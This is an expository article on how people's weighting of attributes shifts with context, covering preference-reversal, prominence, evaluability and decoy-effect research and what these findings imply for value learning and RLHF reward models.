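# How human priorities shift with context, and whether AI systems can learn the pattern

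## Attribute weights, context and learning from human choices

People who choose between options usually care about several things, such as price and safety in a car, or thoroughness and brevity in an answer. How much each one matters varies with the occasion. A driver who reads crash-test results closely before buying a family car may look only at the price when renting one for a day. Psychologists have studied such shifts since at least the 1960s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too, because many AI systems get their objectives from records of human choices.

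An attribute is a property of an option that people care about, and its weight is how much a difference in it affects the choice. Context is anything other than the options' own attributes that can change the weights.

Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) made an early case for this approach. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, yet a program can learn to recognise cats from labelled examples. Soares suggested treating human goals in the same indirect way, and called them "complex, culturally laden, and context-dependent". How much context-dependence matters depends on how the system uses what it learns. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts imitation, which at best matches human performance, with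 learning a utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes that a capable system could then pursue better than people do. An imitator that has watched someone choose in a hurry can copy that choice the next time the person is hurried. A system with a learned utility function also applies it in situations nobody demonstrated, along with any mistake about the weights. Personal agents already act on inferences about what users want. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises assistants that learn what matters to a user and start refund requests on approval, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a companion feature that completes purchases the user has approved.

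### Preferences, goals and values

A preference ranks one option above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can mean a disposition to choose the first option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. A goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about, such as finishing a report by noon. Values, in the paper, are the evaluative concepts that people apply when they decide, such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty.

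A person's goals and preferences can change while their values stay the same. An editor who values accuracy will want a long, sourced answer when checking a fact and a two-line answer when the page is due in five minutes, but presumably cares about accuracy in both cases.

Much of the research literature does not distinguish the three ideas. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is shaky, since annotators agreed on whether values were treated as static or dynamic only 51% of the time. The sample is also biased towards preferences because it was built from citations to four well-known papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback"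 in their titles. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), who started from a database search in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found a similar problem across the 172 papers they analysed, where definitions of value alignment itself were inconsistent, shallow or missing.

### The weighted sum

The standard way to get from attributes to a preference is to add them up. Give option x a score xₖ on each attribute k, give each attribute a weight wₖ, and the utility of the option is

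U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = Σ wₖxₖ

The person prefers whichever option has the higher utility. In practice, the scores are features, which are measurable quantities that a model uses to describe an option. These may not match the attributes as people perceive them. Word count, for example, is only a rough measure of brevity. Researchers still use the formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, defines reward as a vector of weights multiplied by a vector of features.

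Suppose an AI system produces two answers to the same question, one thorough and one brief, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 on two attributes.

| | Thoroughness | Brevity | Utility with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Utility with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Brief answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A person reading at leisure to learn a subject might give thoroughness a weight of 0.7 and brevity a weight of 0.3. The thorough answer then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the brief one scores 0.55. On a railway platform with a train coming in, the same person might weight thoroughness at 0.4 and brevity at 0.6, and the brief answer then scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.48. This is a preference reversal, a change in which of two options someone prefers when only the context has changed.

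If thoroughness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the thorough answer leads by 0.5w − 0.7(1 − w), or 1.2w − 0.7. This lead reaches zero when w is about 0.58. A small drop in w from 0.60 to 0.56 therefore reverses the preference, while a drop several times larger, from 0.90 to 0.65, does not. So a steady choice is poor evidence of steady weights. If one answer had been better on both attributes, it would have won under any positive weights, and the choice would have given no information about them.

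Adding up weighted attributes assumes that people trade one attribute for another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of 0.7 in brevity always makes up for a loss of 0.3 in thoroughness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always have such a rate. In their example, someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom may be unable to rank the options at all. They accept that people do know how to make trade-offs in narrower matters, such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

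Their other objection is more serious for a study of shifting weights. Some attributes cannot be determined from the option alone. To judge whether an answer is helpful, one has to estimate what the person asking is trying to do. A new goal might then change an answer's helpfulness score without changing the weight on helpfulness, and the resulting choice could look exactly as if the weight had changed.

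### From utilities to choices

Real people do not pick the higher-utility option every time, so a learner needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. In its original form each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how writing each strength as an exponential turns this into a logistic function of the difference in scores. With an extra factor β for how consistently the person chooses, the rule reads

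P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows they come to choose the better one almost every time. With β at 10, the thorough answer leads by 0.14 for the reader at leisure, who picks it about 80% of the time. On the platform, where it trails by 0.22, the reader picks it about 10% of the time.

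If the weights are fixed, the rule can account for inconsistent choices only as noise. When someone takes the thorough answer on Sunday and the brief one on Monday, the formula treats the difference as partly random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human departures from the optimum are often systematic, and weights that shift with context are a clear example.

The same logic applies beyond pairs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon and colleagues, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set, including some that do not look like choices. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one course of action out of all the possible ones, and someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen that push over other pushes. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained systems on six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations,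 corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions. All six could support learning, and in some of the ten test environments a few matched expert performance. But a program generated all the feedback from one underlying reward, so the six kinds agreed by design about what mattered. The study therefore could not test whether people express the same weights when they rate as when they compare.

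### Reward models and a single set of weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley-Terry rule to language models, and Lambert describes it in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one score per response. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ the logistic function. Third, they use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make the language model favour responses that score well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) had described the same division between learning what to achieve from the user's feedback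 and training a system to achieve it. The reward model still computes a weighted sum, because the added layer is typically linear and applies one fixed set of weights to whatever features the network has learned, though those features need not correspond to thoroughness, brevity or anything else a person would name.

A reward model is fixed in the sense that its scoring function stays constant. It scores a response together with its prompt, so it can learn that a request for a quick summary calls for a short answer. But the same prompt and response get the same score regardless of who is asking, why, or when. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning was developed around rewards that don't change, whereas human preferences drift.

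Suppose half the comparisons between the two answers come from leisurely reading and half from the railway platform, but the dataset doesn't record which are which. People pick the thorough answer 80% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, or about 45% overall. A model with fixed weights and β at 10 fits that figure best with a thoroughness weight of about 0.57, which nobody in the data ever had. It predicts a narrow preference for the brief answer in both settings, although people strongly preferred the thorough answer when reading at leisure and the brief one on the platform.

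### What can move the weights

Five kinds of context come up again and again in research on choice:

- The form of the question. Asking which answer is better is one way to get at a preference. Asking for marks out of ten, or for how many minutes of extra reading the thorough answer is worth, are others, and they may draw out different weights.
- The other options. A third answer on the screen can change how the first two compare, even if nobody picks it. The Bradley-Terry rule has no room for this, because it computes the odds between two options from those two alone.
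- The current goal. A student revising for an exam and a student checking one date want different things from the same history question.
- The situation, including time pressure, the stakes, and who else will see the result.
- The passage of time. People learn, reflect and adapt to what is available. On a shorter scale, someone judging hundreds of responses in a row may not apply the same standard at the end as at the start.

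These kinds of context overlap, since a deadline is part of the situation and also changes what the person is trying to do. In the weighted sum, each kind would replace the constant wₖ with wₖ(c), a weight that depends on the context c. Learning a person's priorities then means learning how the weights vary with c, which takes far more data than learning one number per attribute.

### Stored and constructed preferences

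It also matters what an expressed preference is evidence of. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) introduces the rival views with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire says he calls the pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

The umpires who think a pitch is a ball or a strike before they call it represent the stored view, that a preference exists before anyone asks about it and people report it, perhaps with some bias. The other umpire represents the constructed view, that people form a preference when asked, using whatever reasons and reference points the question brings to mind. Slovic finds the evidence more compatible with construction, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical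 treatments. He writes that in such cases people do not read their preferences off a "master list".

Much of the dispute concerns procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ordering of options. A stored preference can depend on context. A person could have a settled policy of wanting long answers on quiet evenings and short ones on train platforms, so shifts that follow the goal or the situation fit either view. Shifts that follow the wording of the question are harder to explain as stored preferences, because what the person would receive has not changed. A defender of stored preferences has to say that at least one of the replies was a misreport. Experiments have found many such shifts, though people may also misreport a preference they do have.

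If preferences are stored, value learning can treat the effects of question wording as measurement error, and better questions should give more accurate estimates of the underlying weights. If people construct their preferences, there may be no single set of weights to estimate, and whoever designs the question influences the answer. Slovic quotes a remark from a paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects, whereas the stored view would make them archaeologists.

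Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a model in which preferences can be partly stored and partly constructed. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, settles how much each value counts in the case at hand, and then decides. The values can last for years, while the person sets the weights on the spot. They add that people may keep the results of earlier deliberation and reuse them out of habit, so a preference that looks stored today could be one the person constructed long ago.

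## How the form of a question changes attribute weights

A gamble has two obvious attributes, the chance of winning and the size of the prize. In the late 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people go mostly by the chances when they choose between gambles, and mostly by the money when they put a price on one. They suspected that, with the right pair, they could get the same person to choose one gamble and ask a higher price for the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea with pairs like this:

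- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had picked the safer bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had picked the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it, so carelessness is an unlikely cause. The students had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, and the marks were just as high in the pairs they later reversed, so they were not indifferent between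 the bets.

The bets in that experiment were imaginary. In a later one, 14 students played the bets for real winnings, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before committing to a final one. When they had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. They made the opposite reversal 11% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept the transcript of an interview with a student who chose the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, the most he could win from it, and priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

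The researchers proposed that a seller starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough, while someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The bigger the riskier bet's prize relative to the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. Participants in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, rather than the least they would sell it for, and they produced fewer of the predicted reversals than sellers had. Selling prices for the riskier bets had averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. The price people name therefore depends on whether they are asked to buy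 or sell.

A reversal of this kind could mean that people's preferences are circular, or that one of the two procedures distorts them. *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) describes a way to tell which. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The experimenter also offers a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. A person who priced the riskier bet at $6 but takes the $5 instead has overpriced that bet. In a study of 18 such sets, overpricing of the riskier bet was the main cause of reversals, and circular preferences accounted for less than a tenth of them.

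### Choosing and matching

Setting a price is a special case of matching, in which a person fills in a missing number so that two options become equally attractive. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared matching with choosing, using problems that mostly didn't involve gambling. In one problem, about 600 people die on Israel's roads each year, and the transport ministry is considering one programme that would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million and another that would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the first programme.

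Other people saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone might decide, for instance, that the first programme would be as attractive as the second if it cost $40 million. Since it actually costs $55 million, that person should prefer the second. By this inference, 4% of people favoured the first programme. It costs $43 million more than the second and saves 70 more lives, which works out to about $614,000 per additional life saved. Most people who chose directly between the programmes were apparently willing to pay that much, while almost none of those who filled in a missing figure were.

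The researchers called this the prominence effect: the more important attribute, here lives, gets more weight in choice than in matching. Their contingent-weighting model makes the weights depend on the response mode r, meaning the kind of answer the question calls for. In its simplest form,

U_r(x) = w₁(r)x₁ + w₂(r)x₂

where the first attribute is the prominent one. The prominence effect then amounts to the ratio w₁/w₂ being larger for choosing than for matching.

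In the previous section's example, the thorough answer scored 0.9 on thoroughness and 0.2 on brevity, and the brief answer scored 0.4 and 0.9. The thorough answer wins whenever thoroughness counts more than 1.4 times as much as brevity. If the ratio is 2 when a reader chooses between the answers, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the thorough answer leads by 0.67 to 0.57. Now suppose the ratio falls to 1 when the same reader does a matching task, stating how brief the thorough answer would have to be to equal the brief one. The brief answer is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the thorough answer needs a brevity score of 0.4 to equal it. Its actual score is only 0.2, so an observer would conclude that the reader prefers the brief answer.

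In gambles, probability and prize multiply, so the model applies to their logarithms. A person prefers the bet with the higher value of log P + a·log X, where P is the chance of winning, X the prize and a the relative weight on money. Between a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16, the person prefers the safer bet if a is below about 0.83. Slovic and his co-authors report that when the model was fitted separately to 179 people's choices and prices, a was higher in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

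The form of a question can greatly change the ratio between attribute weights. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, asked students about medical treatments that varied in effectiveness and pain relief. Effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief when students matched treatments, and 4.25 times when they rated treatments from 0 to 100. The exact figures are not very reliable, because each group had only 16 people and the researchers had to drop four from the rating group whose ratings gave pain relief a zero or negative weight.

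### Why the weights move

One explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when the answer has to be in the same units. Slovic and his colleagues first tested it on forecasts, which don't involve preferences. They gave 77 students the 1986 market value of 12 companies in dollars and each company's 1987 profit rank. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. The 1986 market value received 64% of the weight in the dollar forecasts and 32% in the rank forecasts.

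The same idea predicts fewer reversals when the prizes in a gamble are not money. With cinema passes, dinners and holidays as prizes, reversals between choosing and pricing fell from 41% to 24%. The idea also predicts that reversals will still occur when the payments are money but carry no risk. Students considered pairs of payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. When a new group rated each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it, the earlier one was rated higher 76% of the time, in line with choice. Pricing and rating both involved judging the payments one by one and answering with a number, so the dollar scale seems to have caused the difference. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) adds evidence about attention from an experiment by Schkade and Johnson, whose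 participants could see only one component of a bet at a time. They spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

Scale compatibility cannot be the whole story, though. Slovic and his colleagues put the same 12 pairs of bets to 200 students in four formats, with these results:

| Format | Example | Responses favouring the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Would you rather have a 33/36 chance of $50 or an 18/36 chance of $125? | 76% |
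| Probability matching | What chance of $125 is as good as a 33/36 chance of $50? | 73% |
| Payoff matching | What prize, at an 18/36 chance, is as good as a 33/36 chance of $50? | 49% |
| Pricing | What is the least you would sell each bet for? | 37% |

Compatibility predicts the gap between the two kinds of matching. A choice uses neither scale, so it should fall about midway between them, but it came out level with probability matching. The researchers concluded that probability is also the prominent attribute of a gamble, and that choosing gives it extra weight.

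*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) suggests that choosing favours the prominent attribute because people use a strategy that suits the kind of answer required (strategy compatibility). To choose, people only have to rank the options, so they can use a rough rule such as "take whichever is better on what matters most", but a matching question requires a quantity, so they have to work out a trade-off. In the experiments, choices and judgements of strength of preference favoured the prominent attribute most, ratings less, and matching and money equivalents least. For options without risk, strategy compatibility had a much stronger effect than scale compatibility.

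Selart and colleagues instead stress how simple the answer is. A rating, like a choice, is a single response to several pieces of information, so ratings should show the prominence effect too. They did, but Fischer and Hawkins found that ratings fell in an intermediate position, which suggests that simplicity is not the only factor.

Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, explain the change in weights by the purpose of the task. Under their task-goal hypothesis, the prominent attribute gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. The two accounts agree about ordinary choosing and matching but make different predictions for choice-based matching, where an interviewer adjusts one option through a series of choices until the person can't decide between the two. Each answer is a choice, which should invite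 the rough rule, but the aim is to equate the options. Fischer and colleagues included this method among their tasks and report strong support for the task-goal hypothesis across three studies. The goal here comes from the question itself and is separate from the person's goals in life or at work.

### Changed weights or a changed rule

In the contingent-weighting model, people combine attributes the same way in every question format, and only the weights change. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, argue instead that people see a gamble's chances and prizes the same way in every format, but add them when rating its attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it.

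Switching from adding attribute scores to multiplying them can by itself reverse a preference. Suppose a safer bet scores 0.9 for its chance of winning and 0.2 for its prize, while a riskier one scores 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the scores favours the safer bet, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favours the riskier one, 0.21 to 0.18.

Mellers and colleagues combined six chances of winning with six prizes to make 36 gambles, which some students rated and others priced. If people add the chance and the prize, a bigger prize should raise a gamble's rating or price by the same amount whatever the chance of winning. If they multiply them, a bigger prize should make more difference when the chance is high. Ratings roughly followed the adding pattern and prices the multiplying one. These results contradicted the theory of contingent weighting, in which people multiply in both tasks and only the weights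 change.

The theory also predicts when people will change rules. Adding makes little sense when some gambles pay nothing, because it would rate a 94% chance of winning $0 above a 5% chance of winning $0. When the researchers included zero and negative prizes, the order of the ratings shifted as it would if more people had started to multiply.

This is a serious problem for contingent weighting as an account of ratings and prices for gambles. It is less of a problem for the prominence effect in general, because the experiments did not compare choosing with matching and the road-safety problem has no probabilities to multiply. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also had a broader model in which the rule could vary, although Mellers and colleagues point out that it does not predict when that would happen. If people do switch rules, a learner that fits one set of weights per format may reproduce the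 judgements it was trained on and still be wrong about new combinations.

Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990), in *Preference Judgments and Choice*, raise another possibility, that the form of a question changes how people judge the attribute levels. Eighty students in Gothenburg either chose between two options or rated each from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each individual fact, such as a salary or a number of casualties, helped or hindered what they wanted. Excluding one problem that had not worked as intended, the option better on the important attribute won 70% of the time when students chose, 60% when they rated the two options together and 53% when they rated them on separate pages. Once the researchers accounted for the ratings of individual facts, the format no longer made a significant difference. The format may therefore have changed how students judged the facts without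 changing the weights.

Their version of the road-safety problem was the only one of the eight to show a significant effect by itself. The programme that saved more lives scored 0.85 in choices, 0.83 in paired ratings and 0.58 in separate ratings. Its score therefore depended on whether students saw the programmes together, and hardly at all on whether they chose or rated them.

### Options side by side and options alone

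Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated that difference by keeping the type of answer the same. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, and said what salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

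| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether 10 programs was a lot. They rated how clear an idea they had of each attribute on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Someone looking at one candidate therefore had little but grades to go on, while someone comparing candidates could also use experience.

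Background information can therefore change an attribute's influence too. Hsee and colleagues describe two applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Either score means little to an evaluator who sees only one applicant and knows nothing about the test. An evaluator who knows that the average is 600 will see 610 as good and 590 as bad. The gap should also seem bigger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Hsee and colleagues cite earlier work by Beattie and Baron, which found that information about the range mattered only for unfamiliar things.

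When people see each option alone, they can even value a larger set less than a smaller one. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw the sets separately valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more than a larger set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets together.

In the classic gambling experiments, people chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time, so the effect of the response scale was mixed up with the effect of seeing the bets together. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, separated the two. People favoured the riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them in pairs, whether they were choosing or naming a selling price. That suggests the viewing arrangement, rather than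 the dollar scale, causes the reversal. But the arrangement can't explain why ratings of single options agreed with choices between pairs in the study of delayed payments, or why the two kinds of matching gave different results although both put the two bets side by side. Probably both the arrangement and the scale matter, and their relative influence depends on the options.

### Choosing, rejecting and replication

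*Choosing versus Rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) found that people can favor a different option when asked which of two to choose than when asked which to reject. In its best-known problem, people decided a custody case between an unremarkable parent and one with striking strengths and weaknesses, including a very close relationship with the child and a lot of work-related travel. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% named the second, and when asked which should be denied it, 55% did too. If the weights were steady, the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir attributed this to another kind of compatibility, in which strengths weigh more when people are choosing and weaknesses weigh more when they are rejecting.

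This result has not held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the custody problem with thousands of participants in many countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and Compatibility* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reran all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two showed the original effect, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect. A model that gave negative attributes extra weight whenever someone rejects an option would rely on a pattern that may not exist.

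The same *Many Labs 2* project did reproduce a result from Hsee's 1998 paper. People who saw only one gift rated a scarf that was expensive for a scarf as more generous than a coat that cost more but was cheap for a coat. This supports the claim about separate evaluation, but the project didn't test whether the judgment reverses when people see both gifts.

The reversal between choosing and pricing has the longest record of replication. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found it in 1979 with monetary incentives meant to encourage consistency, and Mellers and colleagues list several more replications from the following years. The prominence effect has appeared in several laboratories, but the Gothenburg results suggest that it can be too weak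 to detect in any one problem, at least when choosing is compared with rating.

### What a learner would need to record

A model can learn these effects only if each judgement comes with a description of the question that is more detailed than "choice" or "rating". The description should include the wording and the units of the answer, since people state different prices for buying and selling. For a matching question, it should also include which number was missing. It should cover whether the person was trying to separate the options or equate them, and everything they could see at the time, including any averages or ranges that would help them judge an unfamiliar attribute.

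The options people saw earlier matter too. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who judges options one after another may remember the previous one and compare the two, so separate evaluation is a matter of degree. The data should therefore include the order of the questions and an identifier for each person.

If every question took the same form, a model trained on even a perfect record of the answers would learn the weights that go with that form but could not discover that another form would have produced different ones. Reward models trained only on choices between two responses are in this position, and if the prominence effect carries over to such choices, they will give the most important attribute more weight than the same people would in an explicit trade-off. To estimate the shift, researchers must give people the same options in at least two formats, as Lichtenstein and Slovic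 did. To tell whether the weights or the rule changed, they also need options that vary each attribute independently across a wide range, like the 36 gambles that Mellers and colleagues used. Judgements of how good each attribute level is, collected as in Gothenburg, would help to show whether people had changed their weights or their view of the facts. Comparisons between ratings and rankings of AI responses provide some of this evidence, but few datasets were designed to provide all of it.

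## How the other options on offer change attribute weights

To see how a third option affects the choice between two others, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices in six product categories. For beer, the students knew only the price of a six-pack and its average score in a blind tasting:

- $1.80, with a quality score of 50 out of 100
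- $2.60, with a quality score of 70

The $2.60 beer costs 80 cents more than the $1.80 beer and scores 20 points higher, so it suits anyone who would pay more than 4 cents a point. If a third beer costs $1.80 and scores 40, nobody should buy it, because the original $1.80 beer scores higher for the same price. But the third beer isn't clearly worse than the $2.60 beer, because it is cheaper.

A decoy like this tends to raise the share of the option that plainly beats it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. The average gain in the experiment was about 9 percentage points, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the favoured options' share of their choices fell from 56% to 53%, a smaller effect. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier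 answers.

The compromise effect favours whichever option is in the middle. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, reprint some of Simonson's earlier data on calculators, in which each group of people saw three of these five models:

| Functions | Chance of a defect within two years | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
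| 32 | 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | | | 24% |

The 16-function and 24-function calculators were about equally popular in group 1, where the 16-function model was the middle option. In group 2, the 24-function model was the middle option, and it led the 16-function model 45% to 26%.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it most resembles. Simonson and Tversky give an example involving petrol, though they also offer another explanation for it. When people could buy 90-octane petrol at $1.14 a gallon or 93-octane at $1.21, 67% chose the 90-octane. When another group could also buy 87-octane at $1.01, 48% chose the 87-octane, 23% the 90-octane and 29% the 93-octane. The 90-octane's share fell by 44 points and the 93-octane's by only 4, so the 93-octane became the more popular of the two.

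### The rules these effects break

The multinomial logit, a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry rule to larger sets, gives each option a share proportional to e raised to its utility. The ratio between two options' shares is therefore the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. All three effects violate this property. In the petrol example, the ratio of 90-octane to 93-octane buyers fell from about 2 to about 0.8.

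Regularity is the weaker requirement that a new option cannot raise the share of an existing one. In 1977 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce called it the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted. The attraction effect violates it, and the compromise effect sometimes does too. In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments on the compromise effect, people split evenly between cameras at $169.99 and $239.99. With a $469.99 camera also on offer, 57% chose the $239.99 camera and 22% chose the cheapest.

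Violations of regularity are better evidence of shifting weights than violations of independence. People with steady weights can still produce the similarity effect, which violates independence, if their tastes differ. For example, drivers who want cheap petrol buy 90-octane when it is the cheapest on offer and 87-octane when that is available, while drivers who want high octane don't change their choice. But steady weights cannot explain violations of regularity, such as when an unwanted decoy makes people switch from one of the original options to the other.

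### Tradeoff contrast and extremeness aversion

Simonson and Tversky proposed two principles to explain these patterns. The first, tradeoff contrast, is that people judge the exchange rate between two attributes against other exchange rates they have seen. With 90-octane petrol at $1.14, moving up from 87-octane costs 13 cents and moving up again to 93-octane costs only 7, so the 90-octane looks like poor value. The researchers also tested a price of $1.08, which swaps the two steps. Among people who chose 90-octane or 93-octane, adding the 87-octane raised the 90-octane's share from 68% to 88% at $1.08, but cut it from 67% to 44% at $1.14. The similarity effect cannot explain the rise. These figures are rough, since each group had only 50 to 61 people and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

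Exchange rates that people saw earlier can also affect their choices. Students first chose among computers whose extra memory cost either $4 or 50 cents a kilobyte, and then among computers where it cost $2. Of those who had first seen the $4 price, 52% chose the larger memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the 50-cent price. This could be sensible, because the earlier prices might have told students what memory normally costs. It is harder to see what useful information the earlier options contained when a similar shift occurred with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or compact discs. Among students who had first seen gifts that traded a coupon for $5, 73% later chose the gifts with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen a rate of $15.

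The other principle, extremeness aversion, is that people give more weight to an option's disadvantages relative to the others than to its advantages. This favors middle options, which have only small disadvantages, while each extreme has a large one. The aversion can apply to one attribute and not another. When people chose between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, the two were about equally popular. When a $64.99 model was added, the cheapest player's share fell to 9%, while the most expensive kept 43%. People seemed to avoid the lowest quality but not the highest price. Simonson and Tversky speculate that quality is the goal of a purchase and price only a means to it, which would link this result to the prominence effect.

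It is less clear that the attribute weights themselves change. Huber and colleagues considered the explanation that a low-quality decoy widens the range of quality on display, so that a 20-point difference seems smaller and counts for less. A beer scoring 30 should then be a more effective decoy than one scoring 40, but moderate and extreme decoys of this type both added about 13 points on average. People may instead compare options in pairs, and the favoured option easily beats the decoy while its competitor does not. In that case, a formula with shifting weights might still predict the choices, but it would misdescribe how people made them.

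### How robust the effects are

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect give every attribute as a number. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people tasted, saw or otherwise learned about at least one attribute without numbers. None showed the effect. In one, people tasted cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and a half-strength version of the grape. The weak drink should have made the normal grape more popular, but its share fell from 53% to 39%.

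The researchers then kept the options the same and varied the display. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy with a 28% chance of $30. When the chances were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. Tradeoff contrast could explain the difference, since it is hard to work out an exchange rate between chance and money without numbers. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports a similar pattern. Only 11 of 91 attempts produced a reliable attraction effect, and pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made it much smaller.

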